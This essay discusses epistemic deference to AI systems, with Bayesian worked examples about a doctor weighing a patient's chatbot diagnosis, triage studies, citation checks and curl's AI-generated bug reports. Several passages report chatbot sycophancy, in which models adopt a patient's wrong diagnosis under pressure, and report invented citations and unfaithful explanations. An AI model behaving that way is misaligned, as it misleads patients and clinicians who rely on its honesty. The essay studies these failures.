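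The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, and you give her view extra weight but sometimes still overrule her. You will make mistakes at her rate when you follow her and at your own, higher rate when you overrule her, so you can match her overall rate only by following her every time.

Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. Humans try to match the pattern by picking green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

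Lackey rejects preemption. She points out that a person who still weighs the evidence, but gives the authority's view so much weight that it always outweighs everything else, will do exactly as well as the rats. A person who follows the authority except when they know the authority is wrong will do better.

She also raises the case of absurd advice. Zagzebski replies that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may trust the doctor's authority less than his own belief that the dose is too high, and so stop treating the doctor as an authority. But to see that the advice is absurd, he has to compare it with what he already knows, which is weighing. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, since choosing the better supported one would again mean weighing.

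Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence, sometimes very strong, that the listener weighs with everything else. Her model is the expert witness at a trial, where the jury often hears one expert from each side and has to reach its own verdict. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) responds to her with a version of the authority view meant to escape these objections, and argues that the adviser view gives up advantages of the authority view.

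Lackey seems right about how people recognise absurd advice. Her better-than-the-rats policies help less than they seem to, because nobody can tell by introspection whether they know that the authority is wrong or only feel sure of it. Suppose an AI system and a doctor judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases with the same information, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the system is right 90 times and the doctor 70 times, they will disagree in about 34 cases. The system will be right in about 27 of those and the doctor in about 7. Overruling the system gives the doctor better results than always following it only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

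### Whether a machine can be an authority

Zagzebski was writing about people. McMyler notes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that her first cases concern the authority of a person's belief, before considering what that person tells us. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it has none for the doctor to adopt.

The German philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks we should revise the definition of an authority so that AI systems can qualify. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes the choice as he sees it. People rely on chatbots much as novices rely on authorities, so we must either deny that chatbots are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or revise the idea of an authority. On Hauswald's account, users defer to an AI system when they take its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for them to believe what the outputs suggest.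 A system that merits this deference is an *artificial epistemic authority*.

Bell replies that this would count far too many things as authorities, including a tree's rings, which are a reliable sign of its age. Mizrahi objects that chatbots are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing talk without regard for its truth, and that they can't take responsibility for their outputs. Hauswald's response in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question is fair. Not caring about the truth is a good reason to distrust a person because it usually leads people to say false things, but testing can show whether it does so in a given system.

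Others separate authority from expertise. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and that people must rely on whichever system predicts most accurately. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a similar critic that a system could be a source of authority without being an expert.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes experts from authorities. An expert has to be better than most people in the community, while an authority only has to be better placed than you. So the same chatbot may be an authority on muscle pain for a man taking a statin, and perhaps for his family doctor, but not for a specialist in muscle disease.

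### When the AI answer may be better than the expert's own

Lange applies preemption to AI systems and finds that the usual objections to it become stronger. A system's success rate can lead users to assume that it has already accounted for whatever they know. It doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, so its failures are harder to spot than a colleague's. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasons in favor of an unexplained output has no other reasons to replace them.

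Lange prefers that the AI's output count as one reason among the user's others. On this view, the user defers to a proven system by default, but holds back or reconsiders when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange presents this as a rival to preemption, but deferring unless something specific is wrong is closer to Zagzebski's view than to Lackey's jury model.

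Suppose an emergency doctor sees a man like Nadav Mendelson, the CrossFit trainee with rib pain. The muscle hurts when she presses on it, but he says ChatGPT keeps recommending that someone rule out a clot in the lung. If she lets the AI's judgement replace her own, she has to disregard the tender muscle and anything else she finds, even a result that makes a clot nearly impossible. If she treats the AI as an adviser, she can take into account that it had only what he typed, which didn't include the result of her examination.

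In a face-to-face consultation, the doctor will nearly always have evidence the AI system didn't consider, which is one of the cases Lange describes. Often the system also won't meet the condition that it be proven in the area in question. Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet the standard for deference, and that narrow tools for reading medical images, tested in clinics and used under supervision, come closest. For now, a doctor who hears an AI answer through a patient will nearly always have grounds to weigh it rather than simply follow it.

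But her advantage may not last for the whole appointment. Lange suggests giving the system the missing evidence and asking again. If she or the patient enters the tender muscle, his pulse and his oxygen level, and the system still recommends ruling out a clot, she can no longer object that it lacked her evidence. She needs another reason to disagree, such as a risk factor it has misjudged or a hospital guideline it has overlooked. If she can't find one, the numbers in Raz's argument start to count against her.

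She can act on the AI's recommendation without pretending to agree with its conclusion. She can say, "I still think it's muscular, but I can't explain why this keeps coming up, so I want to check," and defend that if he questions her. Matilda could have said something similar about Nancy's diagnosis.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

This assumes that the expert can tell how reliable the system is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), considers the human version of this problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, the verdicts of people who assess experts (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A doctor assessing an AI's answer is an unusual novice, because she knows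 the subject and is unfamiliar only with the AI system. The patient can use the same kinds of evidence to judge the doctor.

| Kind of evidence | The expert judging an AI answer | The layperson judging the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Check the reasoning directly and ignore how fluent it is | Ask for a reply to the AI's specific point |
| Agreement | Look for sources that reached the answer separately | Get a second opinion from someone who hasn't heard the first |
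| Assessors and credentials | Look for independent tests or a regulator's approval, for that version and that use | Check the licence and specialist training |
| Interests and biases | Consider the developer's interests and the user's own hopes | Ask whether the expert gains from the advice |
| Track record | Find results on similar cases, preferably with real users | Look for published results, which are often missing |

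Arguments are the kind of evidence that gains the most value when the judge is an expert instead of a novice. The doctor can check the reasoning itself, while Goldman's novice can't follow it and has to rely on indirect signs, such as which expert answers the other's objections better. But the reasons in a chatbot's reply may not be what produced its answer, so a poor explanation from a system that is usually right is only weak evidence that it is wrong this time.

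Agreement between chatbots loses the most weight as evidence. Goldman warned that extra supporters of a claim add nothing if they would repeat whatever their guru believed. Chatbots learn from much of the same text, so three of them may share a mistake, and a worried patient has probably suggested the same guess to all three. Disagreement between them is more informative, because at least one must be wrong.

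A human expert's bias tends to be the same for every client. For example, a surgeon whose income depends on operating may lean towards surgery for everybody. A chatbot's bias also depends on who is asking, because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A doctor assessing its claims therefore has to look for bias in the patient's own messages as well as in the developer's commercial interests.

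Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, since a layperson who can't follow astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Bell lists track record among the features that carry over to machines unchanged, and machines are in one respect easier to test, because researchers can run the same model on a thousand cases. But the models in the Oxford experiment did far better alone than when people used them. A doctor who hears an AI answer from a patient therefore needs a record of how the model performs when people use it, and that record is still missing for current models.

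The patient has the opposite problem. He can read how a chatbot did on a medical exam, but he will rarely find out how often his family doctor's diagnoses turned out to be right. He may have better evidence about the chatbot than about her, so it is unsurprising that he uses it to check what she says. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 311 South Korean psychiatrists and trainees and found that AI had at times become "a competing interpretive reference point" in consultations.

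The patient can put the AI's argument to the doctor and listen to her response. If she explains why the trial doesn't apply to him, she gives him much more evidence than if she only mentions her qualifications. If he then types her explanation into the chatbot and it changes its answer, he learns little, because it might have done the same for a worse explanation.

Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which expert is right can still judge which one explains clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. That advice is riskier when one of the candidates is a chatbot, because a chatbot will patiently explain the same point as many times as asked, whether or not the point is correct.

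## Working out how much weight the claim deserves

However patiently a chatbot explains its answer, the doctor still has to decide how far that answer should change her mind. Bayes' rule gives her a way to work it out. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is:

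odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two.

### One claim, worked through

A woman who has been tired and bloated for months tells her family doctor that, according to ChatGPT, she has coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the gut. Suppose the doctor would otherwise have put the chance at 2%, and that an AI system, given a patient's symptoms and no hint about the diagnosis, names coeliac disease as the leading diagnosis for 60% of patients who have it and 3% of patients who don't. All three numbers are assumptions, though the 60% is close to Claude Sonnet 5's starting accuracy of 60.3% on exam cases in the sycophancy study by Manoranjan and colleagues.

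The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 20 to 49, which is a probability of 20/69, or about 29%.

The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of patients. Of 1,000 patients like her, 20 have coeliac disease, and the AI names it for 12 of them. The other 980 don't have it, but the AI names it for about 29 of them. So about 41 patients come in with this claim, and it is true for 12 of them. The AI's answer raises the probability of coeliac disease about fourteenfold, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

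### When the patient suggested the diagnosis first

If the transcript shows that the woman raised coeliac disease herself and kept returning to it, the doctor needs different rates. These are how often an AI ends up naming a diagnosis the patient is pressing when that diagnosis is true, and how often it does so when the diagnosis is false.

In the sycophancy study's exam cases, Claude Sonnet 5 started with the correct diagnosis 60.3% of the time. When the simulated patient argued for the correct diagnosis, the model kept 75.0% of the diagnoses it had got right, and it moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 6.7% of all conversations. It therefore ended on the correct diagnosis about 52% of the time (0.603 × 0.750 + 0.067). This drop seems odd, given that the patient was right. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that some of their simulated patients kept arguing even when the model already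 agreed with them.

When the patient pushed for a similar but wrong alternative, the model adopted it in 10.7% of conversations. The likelihood ratio is 52 divided by 10.7, or about 4.9, which raises the woman's probability from 2% to only 9%.

Even 9% may be slightly too high. The 10.7% leaves out conversations in which the model made the patient's mistake before the patient mentioned it. It also covers both published case reports and exam cases, whereas the 52% covers only exam cases. The simulated patients pushed only after the model's first answer, so a hunch in the opening message might have a different effect.

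Other models adopted wrong diagnoses more often. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the close alternative 15.7% of the time, and the average for all nine models across the different kinds of wrong diagnosis was 23.2%. If those systems also named a true diagnosis 52% of the time, the woman's probability would be about 6% at the first rate and 4% at the second. If an AI instead confirms a patient's correct hunch 90% of the time, the three false rates give 15%, 10% and 7%. All of these results are well below 29%. One open model, Gemma-3-27B, adopted the correct diagnosis only 1.4 percentage points more often than a close wrong one, so its agreement with a patient is very weak evidence.

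The patient's hunch may be evidence too, because people who suspect coeliac disease may have noticed that bread makes them ill. Suppose that people who have the disease are twice as likely to suspect it as people who don't. The doctor can then multiply the odds by 2 for the hunch and by 4.9 for the answer ChatGPT gave after hearing it, which raises the probability from 2% to about 17%. If she replaces the 4.9 with 20, the ratio for an unprompted answer, she gets 45%, but that counts the hunch twice, since ChatGPT named the disease partly because the patient had. If the hunch rests only on the tiredness and bloating, which the doctor has already considered, she shouldn't count it at all.

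Patients sometimes add that the AI stuck to its answer when they argued with it, but this is very weak evidence that the answer is right. On exam cases, Claude Sonnet 5 kept 79.4% of its correct diagnoses when a patient argued for a close alternative. Its starting accuracy and overall rate of change imply that it also kept about 72% of its wrong ones. It was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to keep a correct diagnosis as a wrong one.

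### Asking until the answer fits

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so people can try again for a different answer. TechSpot reports that Google's AI summaries sometimes change when someone repeats a search seconds later. Suppose the woman never mentioned coeliac disease but asked about her symptoms in five separate chats, and she shows the doctor one that named it. If the five answers are independent, the chance that at least one names it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, if she has the disease, and 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, if she doesn't. The ratio of these chances is about 7, down from 20 for a single chat, which lowers the probability that she has the disease from 29% to about 13%.

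Someone who gets four replies about stress and one about coeliac disease may feel taken seriously only when she reads the last one, and may forget the others without meaning to hide them.

Those four replies are evidence as well. If the doctor learns that exactly one chat in five named the disease, she should multiply the ratio of 20 by 0.40/0.97 for each of the four misses. The result is about 0.6, which lowers the probability to 1.2%, less than it was before anyone consulted an AI. If two of the five chats had named the disease, the probability would rise to 36%. It is therefore very useful to ask what the AI said the other times, because the answer can turn the claim from evidence for the disease into evidence against it.

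Five answers from one model won't be fully independent, since a model that gives coeliac disease as the answer for these symptoms once will tend to give it again. If all five answers were always identical, asking repeatedly would make no difference and the ratio would stay at 20. The true ratio for a single reported hit probably lies between 7 and 20.

Selection can also happen within a single reply. If ChatGPT listed five possible causes and the woman passed on the one that worried her, the doctor should ask how often coeliac disease appears anywhere on such a list. It surely appears for much more than 3% of tired, bloated people who don't have the disease.

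### Evidence that overlaps

The doctor put the chance at 2% partly because the woman is tired and bloated, and the AI named coeliac disease because of the same two symptoms. The doctor therefore needs to know how often the AI names the disease among tired, bloated people who don't have it. If the 3% false rate came from patients with every sort of complaint, it is too low to use here, because the AI would rarely suggest coeliac disease to someone with a sore knee. If the rate among tired, bloated people is 15%, the ratio is 4 and the probability is only 7.5%.

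An AI's answer adds most when the system had information the doctor lacks. The woman may have typed that her sister has coeliac disease but forgotten to tell the doctor. Once the doctor reads this in the transcript, she should count the sister's diagnosis directly and give the AI's answer less weight, because the answer was partly based on that diagnosis. The doctor may also have information the AI lacked. If a recent negative blood test has already lowered her estimate to 0.2%, the AI's answer raises it to only about 4%, even at the full ratio of 20.

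Agreement between two chatbots has the same problem, because their training overlaps. If their answers were independent, two unprompted namings would give a combined likelihood ratio of 400 and a probability of 89%. But suppose the second chatbot repeats the first one's answer 80% of the time when that answer is correct and 50% of the time when it is mistaken. The second naming then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the probability is about 40%. If the woman told the second chatbot what the first had said, its agreement adds even less.

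Agreement also doesn't show that the explanation given with an answer is faithful, meaning that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. The subtitle of *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a paper on AI in clinical decisions, lists consensus among "misleading indicators" of faithfulness. And if the doctor consulted ChatGPT before arriving at her own 2%, her estimate and the patient's ChatGPT answer partly come from the same source.

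### What kind of claim it is

A chatbot's reliability depends heavily on the task, so a doctor who has found it reliable on one kind of claim can't assume it will be reliable on another.

Simple facts are the easiest for AI tools to get right. TechSpot reports that when the AI company Oumi tested the AI summaries Google places above its search results, 91% were right in February, after Google moved to its Gemini 3 model. Google called the test flawed and said it didn't reflect how people search. Oumi also used AI tools to do the grading. AI answers are less reliable on subjects where false claims circulate widely. In an audit of five chatbots that HealthDay (2026) describes, experts rated 49.6% of answers about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance as problematic. The answers date from February 2025, and CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions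 half the time* points out that the researchers wrote adversarial questions, which may have exaggerated the problem.

A chatbot's answer can be accurate but incomplete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were highly accurate about oral cancer drugs, but covered only 61.1% and 73.8% of the relevant information, respectively. The gaps were largest on the question about precautions, where accuracy was highest. So a pharmacist can give fair weight to a patient's report that ChatGPT warned against taking a drug with grapefruit, but very little to a report that it didn't mention any problem with grapefruit.

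Models attach citations to nearly everything, true or false, so a citation is weak evidence that a claim is true, though people often treat it as proof. The cited page may not even exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems and found that 3% to 13% were missing from a large archive of old web pages and had probably never existed. Medicine was among the worst fields, with 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failing to open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are about a year old, and the problem seems easy to fix, since broken links fell below 1% once the models could run a link checker.

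Checking whether the source supports the claim is harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions, and told the models to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 75.6%, and the highest for any model was 78.3%. Nearly all the remaining claims were partly supported, as when a quotation backs the drug but not the dose. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, Claude Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of its poorly supported claims, but the model had quoted too little of them.

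These models were given the right documents. Searching the open web is less controlled, and The Decoder reports that in Oumi's test the linked pages did not fully support 56% of Google's correct answers, up from 37% with the older Gemini 2. A quotation that supports only half of a claim is a reason to check the other half, but it is weak evidence that the claim is false.

Published figures for diagnostic accuracy range from about 20% to 95%, mostly because the tests differ. The highest come from the models in the Oxford experiment when they worked from the full written scenario. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a test near the bottom, in which researchers gave several chatbots 29 cases the way a teacher might give them to medical students, for example by saying only that a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain. The chatbots jumped to conclusions and were wrong 80% of the time. In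 the sycophancy study, Claude Sonnet 5's starting accuracy on unusual published case reports was 28.4%, less than half its figure for exam cases, though the scoring of the case reports marked down correct answers that weren't specific enough. An expert deciding how far to trust an AI's diagnosis should therefore look first at how much information the system had, and then at how common the condition is.

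An AI system's recommendations are less reliable than its diagnoses, even when both come from the same model. Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the Oxford models scored 95% for naming conditions but 56% for choosing the right care. A recommendation also depends on what the patient wants and what the local clinic can offer, information the system often lacks. Chatbots also tend to suggest too many tests. The woman's doctor could reasonably accept that coeliac disease is possible but ignore ChatGPT's advice to stop eating bread straight away.

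### How urgent it is

The most widely reported test of urgency advice is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors had agreed how quickly each invented patient needed care, on a four-step scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale, where it was right in 93.0% of cases that could wait weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

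The AI did badly on both the most and least urgent cases. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of the cases that didn't need one, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One reply mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it. The tool missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses to textbook cases such as stroke and meningitis.

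These figures can be turned into likelihood ratios. The tool advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours in 76.9% of the cases where that was right and in 51.6% of the emergencies, so that advice multiplies the odds of an emergency, rather than an urgent problem, by about 0.67. A doctor who thought the chance of an emergency was 20% should still think it is about 14%. Advice to go to the emergency department is stronger evidence. The tool gave it in 48.4% of emergencies and in at most 23.1% of urgent cases, so it at least doubles the odds. Both ratios are rough because they are based on only two emergency illnesses, but the reassuring answer clearly deserves less weight than the alarming one.

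The tool's crisis warning was also unreliable. A banner offering help appeared in all 16 responses when an invented patient described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the same patient also reported normal test results. A doctor should therefore draw no conclusion from a missing warning.

Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the test did not represent how people really use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) offers some evidence for that objection. The test had required the tool to pick one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. The researchers gave the asthma case to five newer models, 25 times with the letters and 25 times without. With the letters, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6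 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This is a good reason to distrust 51.6% as an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that ordinary use is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health, wrote their 17 scenarios with AI, and used AI to grade the free-text replies. Even with messages that read like a patient's own, the five models they tested chose the right level of urgency only 70.1% of the time, up from 63.6% in the exam format. When they ran the original test's prompts for the two emergencies, GPT-5.2 was right every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the asthma attack in only 7 of 16 attempts.

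OpenAI has since announced a newer product, Health in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*. More recent results look better. In October 2026, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reported that six models chose the right urgency in 89.11% of responses about urinary and kidney problems. They recognised emergencies well, and their errors were mostly in telling patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home. However, half of the 50 cases were emergencies, a far higher share than a family doctor sees.

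### When nobody knows the rates

The final percentage deserves little trust, because a doctor may have no idea whether ChatGPT names coeliac disease for 3% of healthy people or 10%. She may also think that precise sums built on guesses are worse than ordinary judgement, but several conclusions hold for any reasonable guess. The table shows how the example changes when the prior is 1% or 5% instead of 2%.

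| How the AI came to name coeliac disease | Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 2% | From 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, in the only chat | 20 | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| Unprompted, in at least one of five chats, with only the hit reported | 7 | 7% | 13% | 27% |
| After the patient pressed the diagnosis (Claude Sonnet 5's rates) | 4.9 | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Unprompted, in exactly one of five chats, with all five reported | 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |

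The rows are in the same order in every column, but the columns differ a great deal. The doctor's own estimate therefore matters about as much as anything the AI contributed, and it is the number she is best placed to improve.

The broad conclusion also holds over a wide range of rates. Suppose an unprompted AI names the disease for 40% to 90% of patients who have it and 1% to 10% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is then between 4 and 90, which raises a prior of 2% to between 7.5% and 65%. Even the low end nearly quadruples the probability, so the doctor can't justify ignoring the answer. If the patient ran five chats and reported only one that named the disease, a ratio of 4 falls to about 2.3 and a ratio of 90 to about 20.

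If the doctor can estimate only one rate, it should be the false positive rate, meaning how often the AI names the disease in people who don't have it. The AI can't flag more than 100% of true cases, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false positive rate. If the AI names coeliac disease for one in ten tired people who don't have it, the ratio is at most 10, and a 2% prior can rise to at most 17%. The doctor can roughly estimate the false positive rate by typing a few ordinary cases of tiredness into the same app. She can also skip the rates and use her own patients' results. If 2 of the last 20 patients who brought her this claim turned out to have the disease, 10% is a fair starting point for the next one.

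A claim can overcome a very low prior if the evidence for it would almost never appear were the claim false. Suppose a mathematician gives a hobbyist's proof of a famous conjecture one chance in 10,000 of being sound. Even if a chatbot is 20 times as likely to call a sound proof sound as an unsound one, its assurance raises that chance only to about 1 in 500. But if a proof-checking program has accepted the proof, and the statement it checked really is the conjecture, the chance of a false acceptance is close to zero and the low prior hardly matters.

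### When the expert is the less reliable one

So far we have treated the doctor's estimate as fixed and the AI's answer as uncertain evidence, but sometimes it should be the other way round. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) sent standardised patients to primary care providers in the Chinese city of Luohe and had the patients consult chatbots using the same script. Each patient presented with either asthma or unstable angina (a warning of a possible heart attack). In 40 visits, the providers diagnosed the condition correctly 25.0% of the time, with a plausible range of 11% to 39%. ChatGPT-4o was correct 92.5% of the time and DeepSeek R1 every time. The chatbots could offer several diagnoses, but their lead remained large when the researchers counted only the first.

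These results don't give a likelihood ratio, because every patient in the experiment had one of the two diseases. A chatbot that told everyone with chest pain that they had angina would have scored just as well. The patients also gave prepared answers, which real people don't.

Even so, a provider with that record should change how she calculates the probability. Suppose 10% of the people who come to her clinic with chest pain have angina, and she diagnoses it in 25% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. When she examines someone and concludes it isn't angina, her conclusion multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.8, so the chance falls only to about 8%. If the patient then says that ChatGPT named angina unprompted, and the system does so for 92.5% of patients with angina and, say, 20% of those without it, the chance rises to about 29%, though she would have sent the patient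 home if she had treated her own conclusion as final.

Few experts know their own rates as well as the providers in Luohe could now know theirs. A family doctor can still notice that she sees a condition once in several years, or rarely learns what became of the patients she reassured. In those cases, the share of similar patients who turn out to have the disease is a better starting point than her impression of the patient.

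## Deciding how much checking to do

Suppose the doctor has put her tired, bloated patient's chance of coeliac disease at 9%. That is high enough to justify a blood test, but too low to justify passing a tube down the woman's throat to take samples of her gut. The same rule gives both answers. It says to check a claim when

probability that the claim is true × loss avoided by catching it > cost of the check

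The break-even point, the lowest probability at which a check is worth doing, is the burden of the check divided by the loss. The loss is how much worse off the person would be if nobody caught the problem now than if someone did. If catching it would change nothing, as with identifying which harmless virus caused a cold, no check is worth doing, however likely the claim is to be true.

### Three checks with prices attached

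The prices here are assumptions, in pounds, because minutes, needles and years of illness have to go on one scale somehow.

Suppose a patient tells his doctor that, according to a large trial, his statin is causing his aching thighs. Looking up the trial takes two minutes, or £4 of the doctor's time. If he is right, she can move him to a different drug and spare him months of pain, a benefit worth perhaps £400. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the chance that he is right is above 4/400, or 1%, so she should look up almost any citation that isn't absurd.

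A blood test for coeliac disease might cost £20, and finding the disease now rather than years later might be worth £5,000. On those figures alone, testing breaks even when the patient has a 0.4% chance of having the disease. The break-even point is higher once biopsies are included. Every positive test leads to one, at £700 including the discomfort and the small risk of injury, and some positives are false. Suppose the test catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without the disease. The table gives the average gain or loss per patient.

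| Chance of coeliac disease beforehand | Blood test, then a biopsy if it is positive | Biopsy straight away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −£14 | −£650 |
| 2% (before anyone consulted an AI) | +£27 | −£600 |
| 9% (the AI agreed after she pressed the idea) | +£316 | −£250 |
| 29% (the AI named it unprompted) | +£1,140 | +£750 |

At a 1% chance of disease, the blood test would seem worthwhile if we ignored false positives, but about 50 of every 1,000 people tested would have an unnecessary biopsy. Counting them raises the chance of disease at which the test becomes worthwhile to about 1.3%. An immediate biopsy becomes worthwhile at 14%, but even at 29% the blood test is the better first step because it spares most healthy people a biopsy.

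The blood test was already worth doing at a 2% chance of disease, before the woman mentioned ChatGPT, so the doctor can order it without deciding how far to trust the chatbot. Arguing about that would probably take longer than the test. The AI's answer matters only when it moves the probability across a break-even point. It could raise the probability enough to justify a biopsy. It could also lower it enough that the blood test is no longer worth doing. If the doctor learns that four of the woman's five chats never mentioned the disease, the chance is about 1.2%, which is so close to the blood test's break-even point that either decision is defensible.

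The chance of a false positive also grows when a patient is tested for every condition on a chatbot's list. If a patient asks for tests for eight conditions, has none of them, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

### What to check first

A cited claim can fail in several places, and it makes sense to start with the place that is cheapest to look at.

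| Question | For the man on the statin | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for the trial's title | Under a minute |
| Does it say this? | Read the summary and the result he is relying on | A few minutes |
| Does it apply to this case? | Compare his drug, dose, age and other medicines with those in the trial | Ten minutes and some expertise |
| What would we see if the claim were false? | Pause the drug under supervision and see whether the ache continues | Several weeks and a small risk |

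Checking that the source exists catches invented citations, including the made-up cases that have turned up in court filings. With current models, reading the source probably catches more errors, since in the test by Zhang and colleagues the quotations were nearly all genuine but often supported only part of the claim. If the citation fails either check, the doctor should go back to the probability she would have given without the trial.

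The last question is the most powerful because answering it means finding evidence that would differ depending on whether the claim is true. Asking "Are you sure?" gives little such evidence, since the chatbot tends to stand by right and wrong diagnoses almost equally often. Pausing the statin is a better test, but muscle pain can also go away by itself.

It is sometimes faster to start with a long check that will settle the matter than with several quick ones that probably won't. Suppose three five-minute checks each have a one-in-ten chance of ending the matter, and a 20-minute check would settle it. Starting with the short ones takes about 28 minutes on average (5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + 0.729 × 20), so the expert should go straight to the long one. This is why software maintainers care so much about being able to reproduce a problem themselves.

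### Security reports at the curl project

The rule treats each claim separately, which works while the expert has time for all of them. When there are too many claims to check, the expert also has to weigh each check against whatever else they would have done with that time, including checking other claims.

The best record of this comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, which runs in an estimated thirty billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. People who think they have found a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, report it to a small security team. From 2019 curl paid for genuine vulnerabilities, an arrangement called a *bug bounty*. Some reporters are professionals and others have little training and hope for a reward, but the team has to decide how much checking to do on every report. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, has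 published counts of the reports over the years.

| When | Volume | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the start of 2024 | 415 reports in all | 15% | 19% were ordinary bugs or similar, 66% were neither |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Includes AI "slop", about 20% of all reports |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | A much larger share were real bugs |
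| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 findings at once | 11% | 80% were ordinary bugs, 9% were neither |

Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* describes a report that arrived on the morning of 28 December 2023. It was in good English, proposed a fix, and claimed that data could overflow its allotted memory in one part of curl. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then questioned the reporter, and closed the report that afternoon because there was no overflow. Bad reports had previously been as easy to discard as spam, but polished ones took longer to reject.

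In a May 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Stenberg said curl would ask every reporter whether they had used AI and would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. The question was a poor screen. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to using AI. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day.

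*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how much time the curl team spent on each security report in July 2025. Three or four people looked at each report, for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability if 5% of reports are valid. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single report could use up all of it.

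Curl ended the rewards at the end of January 2026. It also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March. Stenberg (2026) explains why in *curl security moves again*.

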